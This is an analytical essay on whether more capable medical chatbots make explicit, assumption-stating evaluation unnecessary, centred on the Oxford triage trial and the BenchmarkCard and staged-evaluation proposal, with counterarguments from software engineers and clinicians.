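# Whether more capable AI models remove the need for explicit evaluation in high-stakes use

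## What evaluation before deployment is, and what is in dispute

Evaluation before deployment means testing an AI system before people use it for real purposes. The systems discussed here are large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn from very large amounts of text to answer written questions in prose. Researchers who test these models for medical work mostly give them a standard set of questions and count the right answers. Some people expect the models to become so good that more elaborate testing will be unnecessary. Others hold that medicine, and any other field where one mistake can kill, will need proper testing however good the models get.

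### A headache at the cinema

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) studied how well ordinary people choose medical care with a chatbot's help. It used the case of a 20-year-old student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema and asks a chatbot what to do. The headache could be a sign of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a rare type of stroke that causes bleeding on the brain. Britain's National Health Service, in *Subarachnoid haemorrhage* (2025), advises anyone with a sudden, extremely painful headache that does not go away to call 999, the emergency number, and not to drive to hospital.

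The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which writes clinical guidelines for England, notes in its evidence review *Symptoms and signs* that most people with an acute headache have a benign cause. This makes the case hard, because a chatbot that sent everyone with an acute headache to hospital would never miss a haemorrhage but would be useless for deciding who needs to go.

The recommended next step for a patient is the *disposition*. Bean and colleagues used a five-level scale: self-care at home, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, accident and emergency, and an ambulance. Advice to seek less urgent care than the patient needs is *under-triage*. For example, the student might be told to lie down in a dark room while a blood vessel in his head bleeds. A use of AI is *high-stakes* when errors can cause this kind of harm. The *International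 AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives medicine and finance as examples.

### Tests, trials and real use

*Capability* is how well a model performs a task given to it directly, with no human user in between. Evaluators usually measure it with a *benchmark*, which McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*, define as a fixed dataset of tasks together with a scoring procedure. MedQA, a well-known medical benchmark, consists of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Because the questions and scoring stay the same, anyone can use them to compare two models. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends automated benchmarks especially to organisations short of time, expertise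 or money, but acknowledges that such benchmarks cannot serve every purpose of evaluation.

Many medical tests use *vignettes*, written descriptions of invented or adapted cases, such as the student at the cinema. Three doctors drafted ten vignettes for Bean and colleagues and revised them until they agreed on the best disposition for each. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, then listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Each vignette also includes irrelevant details of the patient's life and medical history, so that the reader has to pick out what matters. Vignettes are attractive because everyone faces the same case and bad advice harms nobody.

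*Deployment* is use by real people for real purposes. In this example, it is the student himself typing in the foyer with a splitting headache. A model may perform better or worse in deployment than in testing, and the difference is the *evaluation–deployment gap*.

Some tests come closer to real use than a benchmark does. In a *randomised controlled trial*, researchers assign people or clinics by chance to receive an intervention or not. People who choose to consult a chatbot may differ from people who don't, for example by being younger or more worried, and chance assignment lets researchers separate the chatbot's effect from the effect of those differences. Bean and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one of three language models or to a control group, whose members used whatever they would normally use at home. This made the comparison fair, but the participants were responding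 to a written vignette about symptoms they did not have.

### What a score takes for granted

Suppose that a model reads the student's vignette a hundred times and recommends emergency care every time. A health service could conclude from this that it can safely offer the model to the public only if several other things were also true.

In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), NIST distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. A perfect record on one headache vignette, or on ten, shows only that the model answered those vignettes correctly. Concluding that it would do as well on headache vignettes in general requires assuming that the tested ones are typical.

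Doctors wrote the vignette, and they specified that the headache was sudden because they know this detail separates a possible haemorrhage from an ordinary bad headache. The student may not know this, and a test with doctor-written questions doesn't measure whether a patient would mention it. Bean and colleagues print two conversations about this case with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. Both participants mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one said that the headache had come on suddenly. The model told one participant to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. The two conversations illustrate what such a test can miss, but they cannot establish how often this happens. Nor can they establish that the missing detail caused the difference, because, as McKinney and colleagues point out, the same input can produce different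 outputs from one run to the next.

A test may also allow no follow-up. The model receives the whole vignette in a single message, and only its first answer counts. The student's conversation may go back and forth for some time. This could help the model, which could ask how quickly the pain came on, as a doctor would. The conversation could also go wrong in ways that a single exchange does not reveal. Test designers can imitate the back-and-forth by having a second language model play the patient from a vignette, but the test then assumes that the simulated patient talks like a real one, and McKinney and colleagues warn that simulated users typically need validation of their own.

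Next, the student in the foyer has to decide what to do, whereas the benchmark treats the model's answer as the decision. He may feel silly calling an ambulance over a headache, wait for the film to end, or ask a friend who tells him to take a painkiller. This is called *decision mediation*, meaning that a person, not the model, makes the final choice. *Healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between whether the model gets the right answer, which a test measures, and whether the patient acts correctly on what the model tells him, which is what matters in use. In the paper's example, if the model correctly diagnoses appendicitis but the patient dismisses the advice, the result is the same as if the model had been wrong.

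Finally, an evaluation needs a definition of success. The student cares about surviving without brain damage. A benchmark measures whether the model's answer matches the doctors' answer, and the trial by Bean and colleagues measured whether the participant's choice matched it. Both are *proxy outcomes*, measures that stand in for the result that matters. Proxies are common in medicine and often sensible. McKinney and colleagues explain that researchers can trace some endpoints fairly clearly to the use of a model, while endpoints with more clinical meaning, such as deaths, also depend on many other things. But a proxy is only as good as its link to the real outcome, and that link can be weak. The choice of score also matters. A model that is right about 95 cases in 100 could still be dangerous if all five errors are haemorrhages it mistook for migraines. For this reason, Bean and colleagues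 counted overestimates and underestimates of severity separately.

### What stating the assumptions adds

Assumptions like these are unavoidable, because every test has to specify who asks, how they ask, and what counts as a good result. The dispute centres on *assumption-explicit evaluation*, the proposal that whoever publishes a score should also write down what must be true for it to predict performance in use, and test those conditions where possible.

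Long before language models, researchers in educational measurement, notably Michael Kane, argued that validity belongs to a particular interpretation or use of a test's scores, not to the test itself. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies this view to machine learning. On this account, an evaluator first states exactly what they want to infer from the score, then gathers evidence for and against the assumptions behind that inference. For example, an evaluator might infer from the same score that a model names the right disposition for vignettes like these, or that it is safe for a frightened student to consult alone, but the second inference needs far more support.

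Writing out the assumptions behind an evaluation helps when someone wants to apply its result in a new setting. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) describes a firm that has a good benchmark result and, separately, a successful check of people working with an AI system on a sample of the firm's own cases. Together, these results do not establish the broad claim that the system works. In the headache case, suppose a model scores well on vignettes and a clinic finds that its nurses give better telephone advice with the model's help. A health service might take both results as grounds for offering the model directly to the public. Writing out the assumptions would make it clear that a nurse asked the questions and made the decision in the clinic, but no nurse would be present when the public used the model.

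Writing the assumptions down also helps to show what further work would settle a doubt. *Task assumptions* are about the inputs and the form of the conversation. An evaluator can check them with conversation data alone, for instance by collecting the messages that people with headaches actually send. *Outcome assumptions* are about what people do with the answer and what happens to them afterwards, so checking them requires observing behaviour or health.

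Writing down the assumptions is not necessarily worth the effort. A health service could list them all without knowing which ones hold, and its chatbot could be very good even if nobody had made a list.

### The objection and the reply

The dispute took its present form in May 2026, in a position paper by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and New York University. In *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) propose a standard document for recording a benchmark's assumptions and a procedure for testing them in stages. Near the end they answer five objections to their proposal. The fifth is that "LLM capabilities will eventually match healthcare deployments, rendering frameworks that make assumptions explicit unnecessary." They name nobody who holds this view and do not develop it further, so the paper includes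 only its opponents' wording of the objection.

In their three-sentence answer, they assert that "regardless of model capability, proper evaluation is necessary in high-stakes domains", including healthcare. They consider current testing "too far removed from reality to guarantee safe deployment", and add that performance on benchmarks is not the same as performance in reality. They say a framework like theirs breaks the gap between evaluation and deployment into parts, so that developers can test models step by step in conditions increasingly close to a real clinic.

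The answer does not quite address the objection. The objection is that *frameworks* will become unnecessary in the future. The first sentence of the answer defends *evaluation*, which is much easier to defend, and the second is about current procedures.

### Three claims and two replies

Part of the trouble is that the objection can mean at least three things.

On its strongest reading, the objection means that no evaluation will be needed. A health service would offer the latest model to the public without testing it for that use, on the assumption that such a capable model can handle a question about a headache. The objection as worded does not go this far, but the opening of the reply is written as if it did.

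A more moderate reading is that ordinary benchmarks will suffice. Someone would still test the model on vignettes, and a high enough score would be sufficient, on the theory that a model that earned it could also draw the missing detail out of the student and persuade him to call 999. This is close to the second objection that Raman and colleagues list, that benchmarks have driven much of the progress in machine learning and healthcare should be no exception. They reply that benchmarks work well for tasks like coding because a test can reproduce the conditions of use, whereas no test environment includes the patient. Which side is right depends on whether models with high scores also get good results with real users.

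One can also accept that models will always need evaluation, including trials with patients, and still argue that writing down the assumptions will add nothing, for either of two reasons. The first is that the assumptions are obvious, since any doctor knows that patients leave things out. Raman and colleagues address this as their third objection. They answer that people from many backgrounds now use the same model for very different tasks and cannot all be expected to know the same things. They add that a practitioner who knows that patients write differently from doctors still doesn't know whether this matters more than the back-and-forth of conversation. The second reason depends on capability. If a model became robust enough to give the student the right advice however he phrased his question, the difference between his words and the doctors' would no longer affect the result, and there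 would be little point in recording it.

The reply also makes two separate claims, that high-stakes uses need evaluation however capable the model is, and that they need this kind of framework. A person can accept the first and reject the second. A hospital that randomly assigns real patients to a chatbot or to usual care, and then counts deaths and disabilities, has evaluated the chatbot very thoroughly, even if it never listed its assumptions. A defender of the framework would answer that the trial covered one model, in one hospital, with the patients who happened to come, and that someone will have to judge whether the result applies to the next model and the next hospital. That seems a fair argument for the second claim, which does not follow from the first.

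The word "regardless" in the reply also needs to be justified by something that a more capable model leaves unsettled. The obvious candidate is that the student still has to decide whether to make the call. Pointing out that today's benchmarks are unrealistic is not enough, because benchmarks may improve along with the models.

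## The case for stating an evaluation's assumptions whatever the model's capability

If a more capable model leaves a gap, the gap should show up when people use a model that already knows the answer. Bean and colleagues, most of them at the University of Oxford, came close to creating these conditions in a trial. They ran it from August to October 2024 and published it in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. Raman and colleagues then used it as the worked example for their framework.

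### The Oxford trial

The researchers recruited 1,298 UK adults through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and balanced the groups so that each resembled the national population. Each participant received £2.25 and worked through at most two of the ten vignettes, which ranged from a common cold to gallstones, pneumonia and the student's haemorrhage.

Three groups each used a different language model through a chat window, without knowing which model it was. The researchers chose GPT-4o because the public was most likely to use it, Llama 3 because anyone can download it and build a medical product on it, and Command R+ because it searches the internet before replying. The control group mostly used a search engine or went directly to a trusted website, usually the NHS's. Each of the four groups produced 600 responses.

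Everyone answered which healthcare service they needed and which medical conditions they had considered in choosing it. The question about services had one right answer out of five. The scoring for conditions was more lenient, because an answer counted as correct if it included any one condition on the doctors' list, even alongside wrong guesses.

The researchers also gave the vignettes and both questions directly to the models, 600 times each. On average the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right disposition in 56.3%, while people using the same models did much worse.

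| Share of cases (%) | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7 | 99.2 | 90.8 |
| Model names one while talking to a user | 65.7 | 67.0 | 73.2 |
| User names one in the final answer | under 34.5 | under 34.5 | under 34.5 |
| Model alone picks the right disposition | 64.7 | 48.8 | 55.5 |
| User picks the right disposition | under 44.2 | under 44.2 | under 44.2 |

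Using a chatbot that could name a relevant condition about 95% of the time made people worse at naming one themselves. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition (right answers for every wrong answer) were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.45 to 2.13. In deciding where to go, the control group did not differ significantly from any of the other groups. People in all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

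### Where the right answers went

The second row of the table shows that the models lost a good part of their accuracy before the user had to decide anything. To find out why, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and vignette. In 16 of them, the user's opening message left out information the model needed, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. One participant with the gallstones vignette never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

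The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, a model first gave a correct suggestion, then added wrong ones after the user supplied more detail. One model gave a participant living in Britain part of an American phone number and then the Australian emergency number.

Users then dropped many of the correct conditions the models suggested. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34% were correct. Users listed 1.33 on average, of which 38.7% were correct. If users took their answers from the chat, these averages imply that they kept about 60% of all suggestions and about 68% of the correct ones, which is not much better than choosing at random. *AI in primary care* (Payne, Bean and colleagues, 2026), written by three of the trial's researchers and a medical student, describes the result as a failure of communication between person and machine, and not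 simply a failure of knowledge.

### Two cheaper tests that missed it

Could a developer have seen this coming without recruiting anyone? Bean and colleagues tried two of the usual methods.

The models answered 236 MedQA questions that mentioned the conditions in the study's vignettes. They mostly passed, with the pass mark set at 60%, but their exam scores had little relation to how well people did with their help. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition while its users scored below 20% on the matching vignette. Some of these comparisons are noisy because they rest on very few questions (six for tinnitus, ten for subarachnoid haemorrhage), but exam accuracy was higher than user accuracy in 56 of 60 comparisons.

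They also replaced the participants with patients simulated by GPT-4o, which worked from the vignette and consulted one of the three models in 300 conversations. The simulated patients chose the right disposition 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, well above the human results. They were also far too uniform, choosing the right disposition either every time or never in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and vignette. When simulated patients scored ten points higher on one vignette than on another, real users of GPT-4o scored about three points higher at choosing a disposition. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between simulated and real results.

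Bean and colleagues concluded that developers should test medical-advice models with people before offering them to the public. In the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026), the senior author, Adam Mahdi, compares this with requiring clinical trials for new medicines. The researchers expected newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but could not tell whether people using those models would do better too.

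### The gap as a sum

Raman and colleagues cite two other studies of the gap, one using real hospital records and one in Nigerian clinics, but they do their arithmetic on the Oxford trial. Write $R_B(f)$ for the score of a model $f$ on a benchmark and $R_D(f)$ for its score in deployment. Then

$$R_D(f) - R_B(f) = \sum_a \Gamma_a$$

where each $a$ is an assumption behind the benchmark and $\Gamma_a$ (gamma) is the change in the score when the evaluator drops that assumption. For the conditions in the Oxford trial the left side is 34 minus 95, or −61 points. The paper leaves off the minus sign and reports each term as points lost.

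If an assumption holds where people will use the model, its term in the sum is about zero. If all the assumptions hold, the benchmark score is a good forecast. But a good forecast does not show that they all hold, because a term that lowers the score and one that raises it can cancel out, and they may not cancel in the next clinic. Raman and colleagues offer the sum as an approximation to help evaluators rank assumptions by importance and decide which to test.

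The paper lists two task assumptions and two outcome assumptions. To test a task assumption, the evaluator collects prompts and responses from the benchmark and from real use, then runs a statistical test of whether both sets could have come from the same distribution. Passing the test is not enough to establish the assumption, because the evaluator may have compared the wrong features of the conversations. The evaluator cannot settle an outcome assumption from transcripts alone.

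| Assumption | Kind | What the benchmark takes for granted | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query distribution | Task | Patients write the way doctors do | Collect queries from both and compare them |
| Interaction type | Task | One message and one reply are enough | Run the model both ways and compare its scores |
| Decision mediation | Outcome | The model's answer is the decision | Run an experiment in which users decide |
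| Proxy outcome | Outcome | The measured result tracks health | Use published evidence linking the two, or run a new trial |

Raman and colleagues estimate how much each assumption contributes to the gap between the benchmark score and participants' accuracy by dropping one assumption at a time. The models alone score 95% on the benchmark. The score falls to 83% when single messages written by patients replace the doctors' text, so they attribute 12 points to query distribution. It falls to 64% when a full conversation replaces the single message, so they attribute 19 points to interaction type. The participants' own answers were right 34% of the time, and the remaining 30 points go to the outcome assumptions. From this, Raman and colleagues claim that better benchmarks could close only about half of the gap and that closing the rest takes experiments with people.

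### Which terms would a better model shrink?

Someone who expects capability to make explicit evaluation unnecessary is in effect predicting that every $\Gamma_a$ will approach zero as models improve. That seems plausible for some $\Gamma_a$.

The problem with query distribution is that patients leave things out, but doctors deal with the same problem by asking questions. Bean and colleagues point out that models for patients will need similar interviewing skills, and there is no obvious reason why a model could not acquire them. The same skills would help with interaction type. A conversation lowers accuracy only while the model handles it badly, and with good enough questions it would raise accuracy.

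Decision mediation is harder to predict. A better model could offer one clear recommendation instead of two or three possibilities, and users might follow it more often, but the workflow around the model also matters. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes two trials in which doctors diagnosed cases with an AI system's help. In a 2024 trial, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 points higher than doctors using conventional resources, although GPT-4 alone beat the conventional group by 16. A follow-up used the same vignettes and scoring but had the doctor and the AI assess each case separately before the AI synthesized the two assessments. The doctors' accuracy rose to between 82 and 85%, compared with 75% with conventional resources. The paper attributes the improvement to the workflow, since the model had not changed. Changing the workflow can therefore reduce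 the loss at this step, but better models will not necessarily eliminate it.

The proxy-outcome term depends even less on the model. Once the student has correctly chosen to call 999, their survival depends on the ambulance and the hospital.

Raman and colleagues' better argument is that a benchmark cannot measure how large the last two terms are, so they do not need to show that these terms will stay large. They point out in their August 2026 article that the only way to learn whether people act on a model's recommendations is to observe them. If a future model explained itself so well that everyone followed its advice, its benchmark score would be the same as if nobody did. Observing users would therefore be necessary even if the results were excellent. This argument can justify the word "regardless" because it does not depend on a forecast about progress. However, it supports observing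 users, and does not yet show that anyone must fill in a form.

The choice of outcome also affects how much greater capability could help. The models alone scored 95% on conditions, so a perfect benchmark score would add only five points. They scored 56% on dispositions, which is 44 points short of perfect before any user was involved, and users scored only about 12 points lower than that. For Llama 3, the difference on dispositions between the model alone and its users was not statistically significant. Raman and colleagues break down only the gap for conditions. The disposition decides whether the student goes to hospital, and the weakness of the 2024 models was the bigger problem on that measure. This is a point in favour of those who expect capability to help.

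### How far to trust the 12, 19 and 30

The claim that benchmarks can close only half the gap depends on these numbers, which are fragile, but the principle that a benchmark cannot measure some terms does not depend on them.

It is unclear what the 83 and the 64 measure, because the paper does not describe how they were calculated. It refers readers to a code repository, and the appendix contains only a second example of the paper's documentation form. The 64 is close to the rate at which models named a relevant condition in the trial's conversations, but Bean and colleagues' rates are 65.7, 67.0 and 73.2%, which average 68.6%. Using that average would reduce the interaction term from 19 points to about 14 and raise the outcome term from 30 to about 35.

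The 83 is more puzzling because Bean and colleagues report no test in which a model answered a single patient-written message, so the figure must come from a separate analysis. Users tended to add information as they went, so it is also odd that the score is so much higher after one message than after a whole conversation. The single-message test may have asked the model to list relevant conditions, whereas in the trial the model answered whatever the user asked, such as whether stress could be the cause. If so, some of the 19-point difference would come from the change in the question rather than from the effect of conversation. The paper doesn't give enough detail to tell.

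The order in which the assumptions are dropped also affects how much of the gap is attributed to each. Raman and colleagues acknowledge this for the individual terms, but say that the total for the task assumptions, 31 points, does not depend on the order. That holds only if both task assumptions are dropped before the outcome assumptions. The fall from 64 to 34 means that about 53% of the right answers remained right after the user's decision. Suppose the same share would remain right if the model worked from the doctors' full text. Dropping decision mediation first would then lower the score from 95 to about 50, a loss of 45 points, leaving only 16 points for the task assumptions. The share of the gap that better benchmarks could close would fall from a half to about a quarter.

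Shapley values, a tool from game theory, are a standard way to handle this. They average the contribution of each cause over every possible order. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) uses them to divide a drop in performance among several causes. Averaging the two orders above gives about 37 points to the outcome assumptions and 24 to the task assumptions. These figures are only as reliable as the supposition behind them, but they show how easily the even split could change.

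The 30 points are also a residual, not a direct measurement, so they include everything that happened between the model's mention of a condition and the participant's final answer. Some participants may have disbelieved the model, and others may have missed the right suggestion among the wrong ones. Others may have understood but written down only the likelier of two conditions, which could lose them the point under the trial's scoring. The May paper attributes the residual to outcome assumptions in general, while the August article assigns all of it to decision mediation. The trial collected no data on anyone's health, so the 61 points do not cover the most important proxy assumption, which links a correct answer to a healthy patient.

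The 34% that the framework treats as deployment performance came from paid recruits working from vignettes, which, as Bean and colleagues note, left out the urgency and stress of a real emergency. Real patients could do better, because they can feel where the pain is and have a strong reason to get the answer right, or worse, because they are frightened and have no tidy description of their illness. The trial is closer to real use than a benchmark is, but by the framework's own standards it is still an evaluation with its own assumptions.

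These results come from one trial, and Raman and colleagues say that their numbers may not generalise. There is evidence that even the direction of a term can change. *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes* compared standard vignettes written by clinicians with vignettes drawn from online posts in which patients described their symptoms to get professional advice. Language models, symptom-checking apps and laypeople were all more accurate on the patients' versions, with odds of a correct answer between 1.5 and 2 times as high. The two sets contained different cases, so the mix of illnesses may explain some of the difference. Still, an evaluator who assumed that patients' descriptions must lower the score would have been wrong here.

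The gap also doesn't show whether people do better with a chatbot than without it, which a health service needs to know when deciding whether to offer one. Answering that requires a comparison with a control group, which the trial included but the formula leaves out. A model could lose 61 points between the benchmark and real use and still be well worth having if people did even worse on their own. In the Oxford trial, people on their own did not do worse, but this can't be determined from the gap alone.

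### Cards and stages

One of Raman and colleagues' two practical proposals is a form called a BenchmarkCard. A benchmark's designers fill in one column once, stating the intended use, who wrote the examples, whether each example contains all the necessary information, whether the test allows more than one turn, whether it treats the model's output as the final decision, and what outcome it measures. Anyone thinking of using a model then fills in another column, recording whether each of these assumptions holds in their setting.

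The paper includes a completed card for the Oxford vignettes as a test of models alone. Seven doctors with an average of 24 years' experience wrote or reviewed the examples, and the card records that this will not hold in deployment because patients will write their own questions. The card lists "partially" for the assumption that the model has complete information, and "no" for each of the assumptions about single turns, final decisions and measured outcomes. Before spending anything on a trial, a health service that read this card would have good reason to doubt that the 95% applied to its patients.

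The other proposal, staged evaluation, is a procedure for acting on the card. It has five steps:

1. Test the model on a benchmark, then compare the benchmark's card with the planned use.
2. Collect data on the task assumptions, such as a sample of messages from real users.
3. Measure how much the score falls when each task assumption goes, and improve the model where the fall is large.
4. Rank the outcome assumptions by importance, using expert judgement and published evidence.
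5. Run behavioural studies or randomised trials on the most important ones.

Raman and colleagues model this on the phases of drug trials, in which researchers move to progressively larger and more complex studies. Evaluators can sometimes make an assumption true instead of testing it, for example by adding reminders so that patients follow the model's advice more often. Raman and colleagues also want a public database of trials and tested assumptions, so that one hospital can reuse what another has learned. The weak point is the rule for moving to the next phase, because practitioners proceed once the remaining losses are "sufficiently small" and decide for themselves what that means. They might accept four separate losses of three points each without considering the total loss of twelve points.

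### Would it help in practice?

Nobody knows yet whether these cards improve anyone's decisions. Raman and colleagues state plainly that they have proposed them without validating them.

The nearest evidence concerns an earlier scheme that happens to have the same name. In *BenchmarkCards*, Sokol, Piorkowski and colleagues (2024) designed a form covering a benchmark's purpose, data, methods, limitations and risks. They had GPT-4o-mini draft 100 cards from published papers, interviewed ten people who use benchmarks and received 25 responses from benchmark authors. Most of the users thought the cards would help them choose and understand benchmarks, and many wanted sample questions added. This shows that people like the idea, but Sokol and colleagues did not test whether anyone with a card chose a better benchmark or whether patients came to less harm.

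Model cards, a similar form that developers publish about their models, give some reason for caution. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reviews studies of model cards and reports that the cards concentrate on the model's details, training data and intended use, and are notably weak on limitations and evaluation procedures, the parts that someone deciding whether to use a model would most need. Benchmark designers might likewise fill in the easy boxes carefully and the awkward ones vaguely.

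A card is also limited to the assumptions its designers thought of. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that a medical chatbot must first, before any diagnosis, turn a person's vague worry into something that can lead safely to care. The card in the May paper has items on whether the examples are complete and who wrote them, but none on whether the user has a question in mind. A designer could therefore answer every item truthfully without recording the assumption that the user does.

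Another objection is cost. Raman and colleagues reply that testing a task assumption takes only a few samples from the intended setting, and that evaluators can use existing expert knowledge to reason about assumptions they can't test. The expense is limited and comes early, and it can save money later because simpler tests are enough once the assumptions have held up. They also argue that cards would help regulators decide who is liable, and that regulators already accept substitute endpoints in drug trials when the real outcome would take too long to measure.

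A few samples are enough to detect only large effects. By the usual statistical conventions (a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), an evaluator would need about 100 cases in each group to detect a fall from 95% to 83%, and about 1,000 to detect a fall from 95% to 92%. Finding no difference in twenty conversations would mean very little. Testing with people can be cheaper than it sounds. The 1,298 participants in the Oxford trial received £2.25 each, a little over £2,900 in total. That excludes the doctors, the researchers and the software, and a trial that followed real patients until they recovered or died would cost far more. But price alone does not explain why researchers so rarely watch people use these systems.

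*Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, a review of studies on deciding whether and where to seek care, found four studies that tested language models, and patients did not enter their own symptoms in any of them. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) collected 11,628 records on medical language models from January 2023 to June 2026. Only 296 of them (2.5%) had a randomised, controlled or prospective design, including 84 randomised controlled trials.

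These figures bear on the objection that the assumptions are too obvious to write down. The objection has some merit, because researchers knew about the problem before chatbots became popular, but knowing about an assumption has evidently not been enough to make people test it. *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps* had already warned that studies using vignettes might overestimate how well such apps work for ordinary users, who enter their symptoms less reliably than researchers do. Most later studies did not change their approach. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), an assessment of 56 medical benchmarks for language models, found a profound disconnect from clinical practice. A form may not change researchers' habits either, and the record of model cards is not encouraging.

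Raman and colleagues' own reply is more convincing. They argue that experts who know all the assumptions still cannot tell which matters most. In *The RepVig framework*, changing the vignettes raised the scores and also changed which apps and language models scored best. A health service that picked the top scorer on the standard vignettes could have picked the wrong product, and it could not have used common sense about how patients write to tell which product that was.

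Rapid progress in AI is another reason to write the assumptions down. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that the median randomised trial evaluated a model released 21 months before the trial's publication, and that half of the trials naming a model did not specify which version they used. The Oxford trial's 34%, for example, looks out of date on its own once there is a newer model, but if the record also shows that users left out symptoms and dropped correct suggestions, the next evaluator knows what to check first.

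## The case that better models will make explicit frameworks unnecessary

Someone could also conclude from rapid progress that explicit frameworks are unnecessary. If models keep improving several times a year, a health service could skip the cards and stages and wait for the next release to close the gap. The people who come closest to arguing this publicly work mostly in software, while the doctors and executives who are most hopeful about medical AI make a narrower claim.

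### Engineers who watch people use it

Some software engineers think *evals*, their term for tests of an AI product, are a waste of time. Their favourite example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, whose developers supposedly didn't use any. Aakash Gupta, who hosts a podcast on product management, recalls hearing from someone who had championed evals at work and now wondered whether that had been a mistake. His guest, Ankur Goyal, said Claude Code's developers could manage without evals partly because engineers who build coding tools have fairly good intuition about what other engineers want. In *Inside Claude Code With Its Creator Boris Cherny*, Cherny describes giving the tool to his team about two days after the first prototype and finding a colleague writing code with it the next day. He advises giving a new tool to people first and seeing how they use it.

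*Evals are a scam and we're being gaslit*, written by someone who runs a start-up for AI agents, argues that numbers rarely capture quality and that quality becomes obvious as you build. Although its title sounds like the strongest version of the view, the post recommends setting up a quality-assurance team to measure how well the product works, and warns that this is very hard to do well. The writer of Steve's Blog thinks the whole backlash is similar, and that people are fed up with "eval theatre", meaning test suites that nobody can interpret and that have never changed a decision. BenchmarkCards could easily become eval theatre too.

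Claude Code is also a weaker example than it looks. Anthropic agrees that teams can get a long way at first by trying the product themselves and trusting their intuition. But according to *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, once many people depend on the product, users complain that it has got worse and the team can't tell a real decline from noise. BestHub's *Decoding Anthropic's Agent Evaluation Methodology* reports that Claude Code began with internal feedback and later gained evals for concision, file edits and over-engineering.

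These engineers actually rely on observing users, which is closer to what Raman and colleagues want than a benchmark is. The difference is how serious a mistake is. A programmer can undo a bad edit, and the colleague who made the tool sits across the room, but the student with the headache has neither advantage.

More capable models have less need for one kind of written framework, the system prompt, which is the set of standing instructions a developer gives a model before each conversation. Simon Willison, in notes on an interview with Anthropic staff, reports that they recently cut Claude Code's system prompt by 80%, and that lists of prohibitions can make the newest models' results worse. This does not show that evaluation frameworks will shrink too, because people use evaluations to check whether the model did the work, not to help the model do it. A developer who deletes most of the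 instructions still has to find out whether the product got worse, and the same Anthropic staff still review critical changes by hand.

### What doctors and executives defend

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, expects models to be better at diagnosis than the vast majority of expert clinicians within a couple of years. Topol (2026), a cardiologist, quotes this prediction in the journal *Daedalus* and complains that such proclamations are vague about the specifics. The prediction is about capability, so someone could accept it and still want trials.

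Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, makes a more practical argument in his New York Times essay *Stop Worrying, and Let A.I. Help Save Your Life* (2026). He objects to holding AI to a far higher standard than doctors set for themselves. He still wants close vetting of AI that acts without a clinician's supervision, and regulation to ensure that patient-facing diagnostic tools are accurate and effective. A chatbot that tells the student whether to call an ambulance would need both.

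So these people defend a weaker claim than the objection that Raman and colleagues answer, but the case for the weaker claim is still serious. They argue that the published failures involve obsolete models, and that a newer model will ask the student how fast the headache came on and explain why it matters. Higher scores have tended to carry over to new conditions, benchmarks were good enough for coding, and every extra month of testing leaves people without help. On this view, a health service needs little more than an up-to-date score.

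### The outdated-model objection

OpenAI made the first of these arguments when NPR asked about the Oxford trial. A spokesperson replied that the trial used an older version of ChatGPT and that the company had since corrected some of the concerns (Riddle, 2026, *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*). The participants' conversations were about a year and a half old by then, so the claim about the older version is true.

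The second half is a claim about current models, so supporting it requires a new trial, or at least a new test with human participants. The claim also covers only OpenAI's product, while a medical app built on Llama 3 may keep using that old model for years.

Applied as a general rule, the objection would rule out every trial, including the favourable ones. Medical trials take longer to run and publish than laboratories take to release a new model, so each trial would be out of date by the time it was published. A health service would then have only benchmark scores to rely on, which are quick to produce because benchmarks don't involve users.

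The spokesperson objected to a second study for a different reason. Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York health system, had found that ChatGPT under-triaged 52% of emergency cases, and the company replied that the study did not represent how people actually use ChatGPT. That may well be right, and the framework exists to record this kind of objection. Anyone who rejects a bad result because the test was unlike real use has to say what real use is like and apply the same standard to good results.

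### A model that asks and explains

If models learned to interview patients as doctors do, much of the loss that occurs in conversation would disappear. Ordinary benchmarks mostly don't measure this skill, because a standard vignette doesn't require a model to ask questions, but a benchmark built around conversation could.

Clear explanation should help with the next step, in which the user decides. Suppose a model gives the right advice in a share $p$ of conversations, users would be right on their own in a share $u$ of cases, and a share $f$ of users follow the advice whether it is right or wrong. The users' accuracy is then

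$$A = f\,p + (1-f)\,u$$

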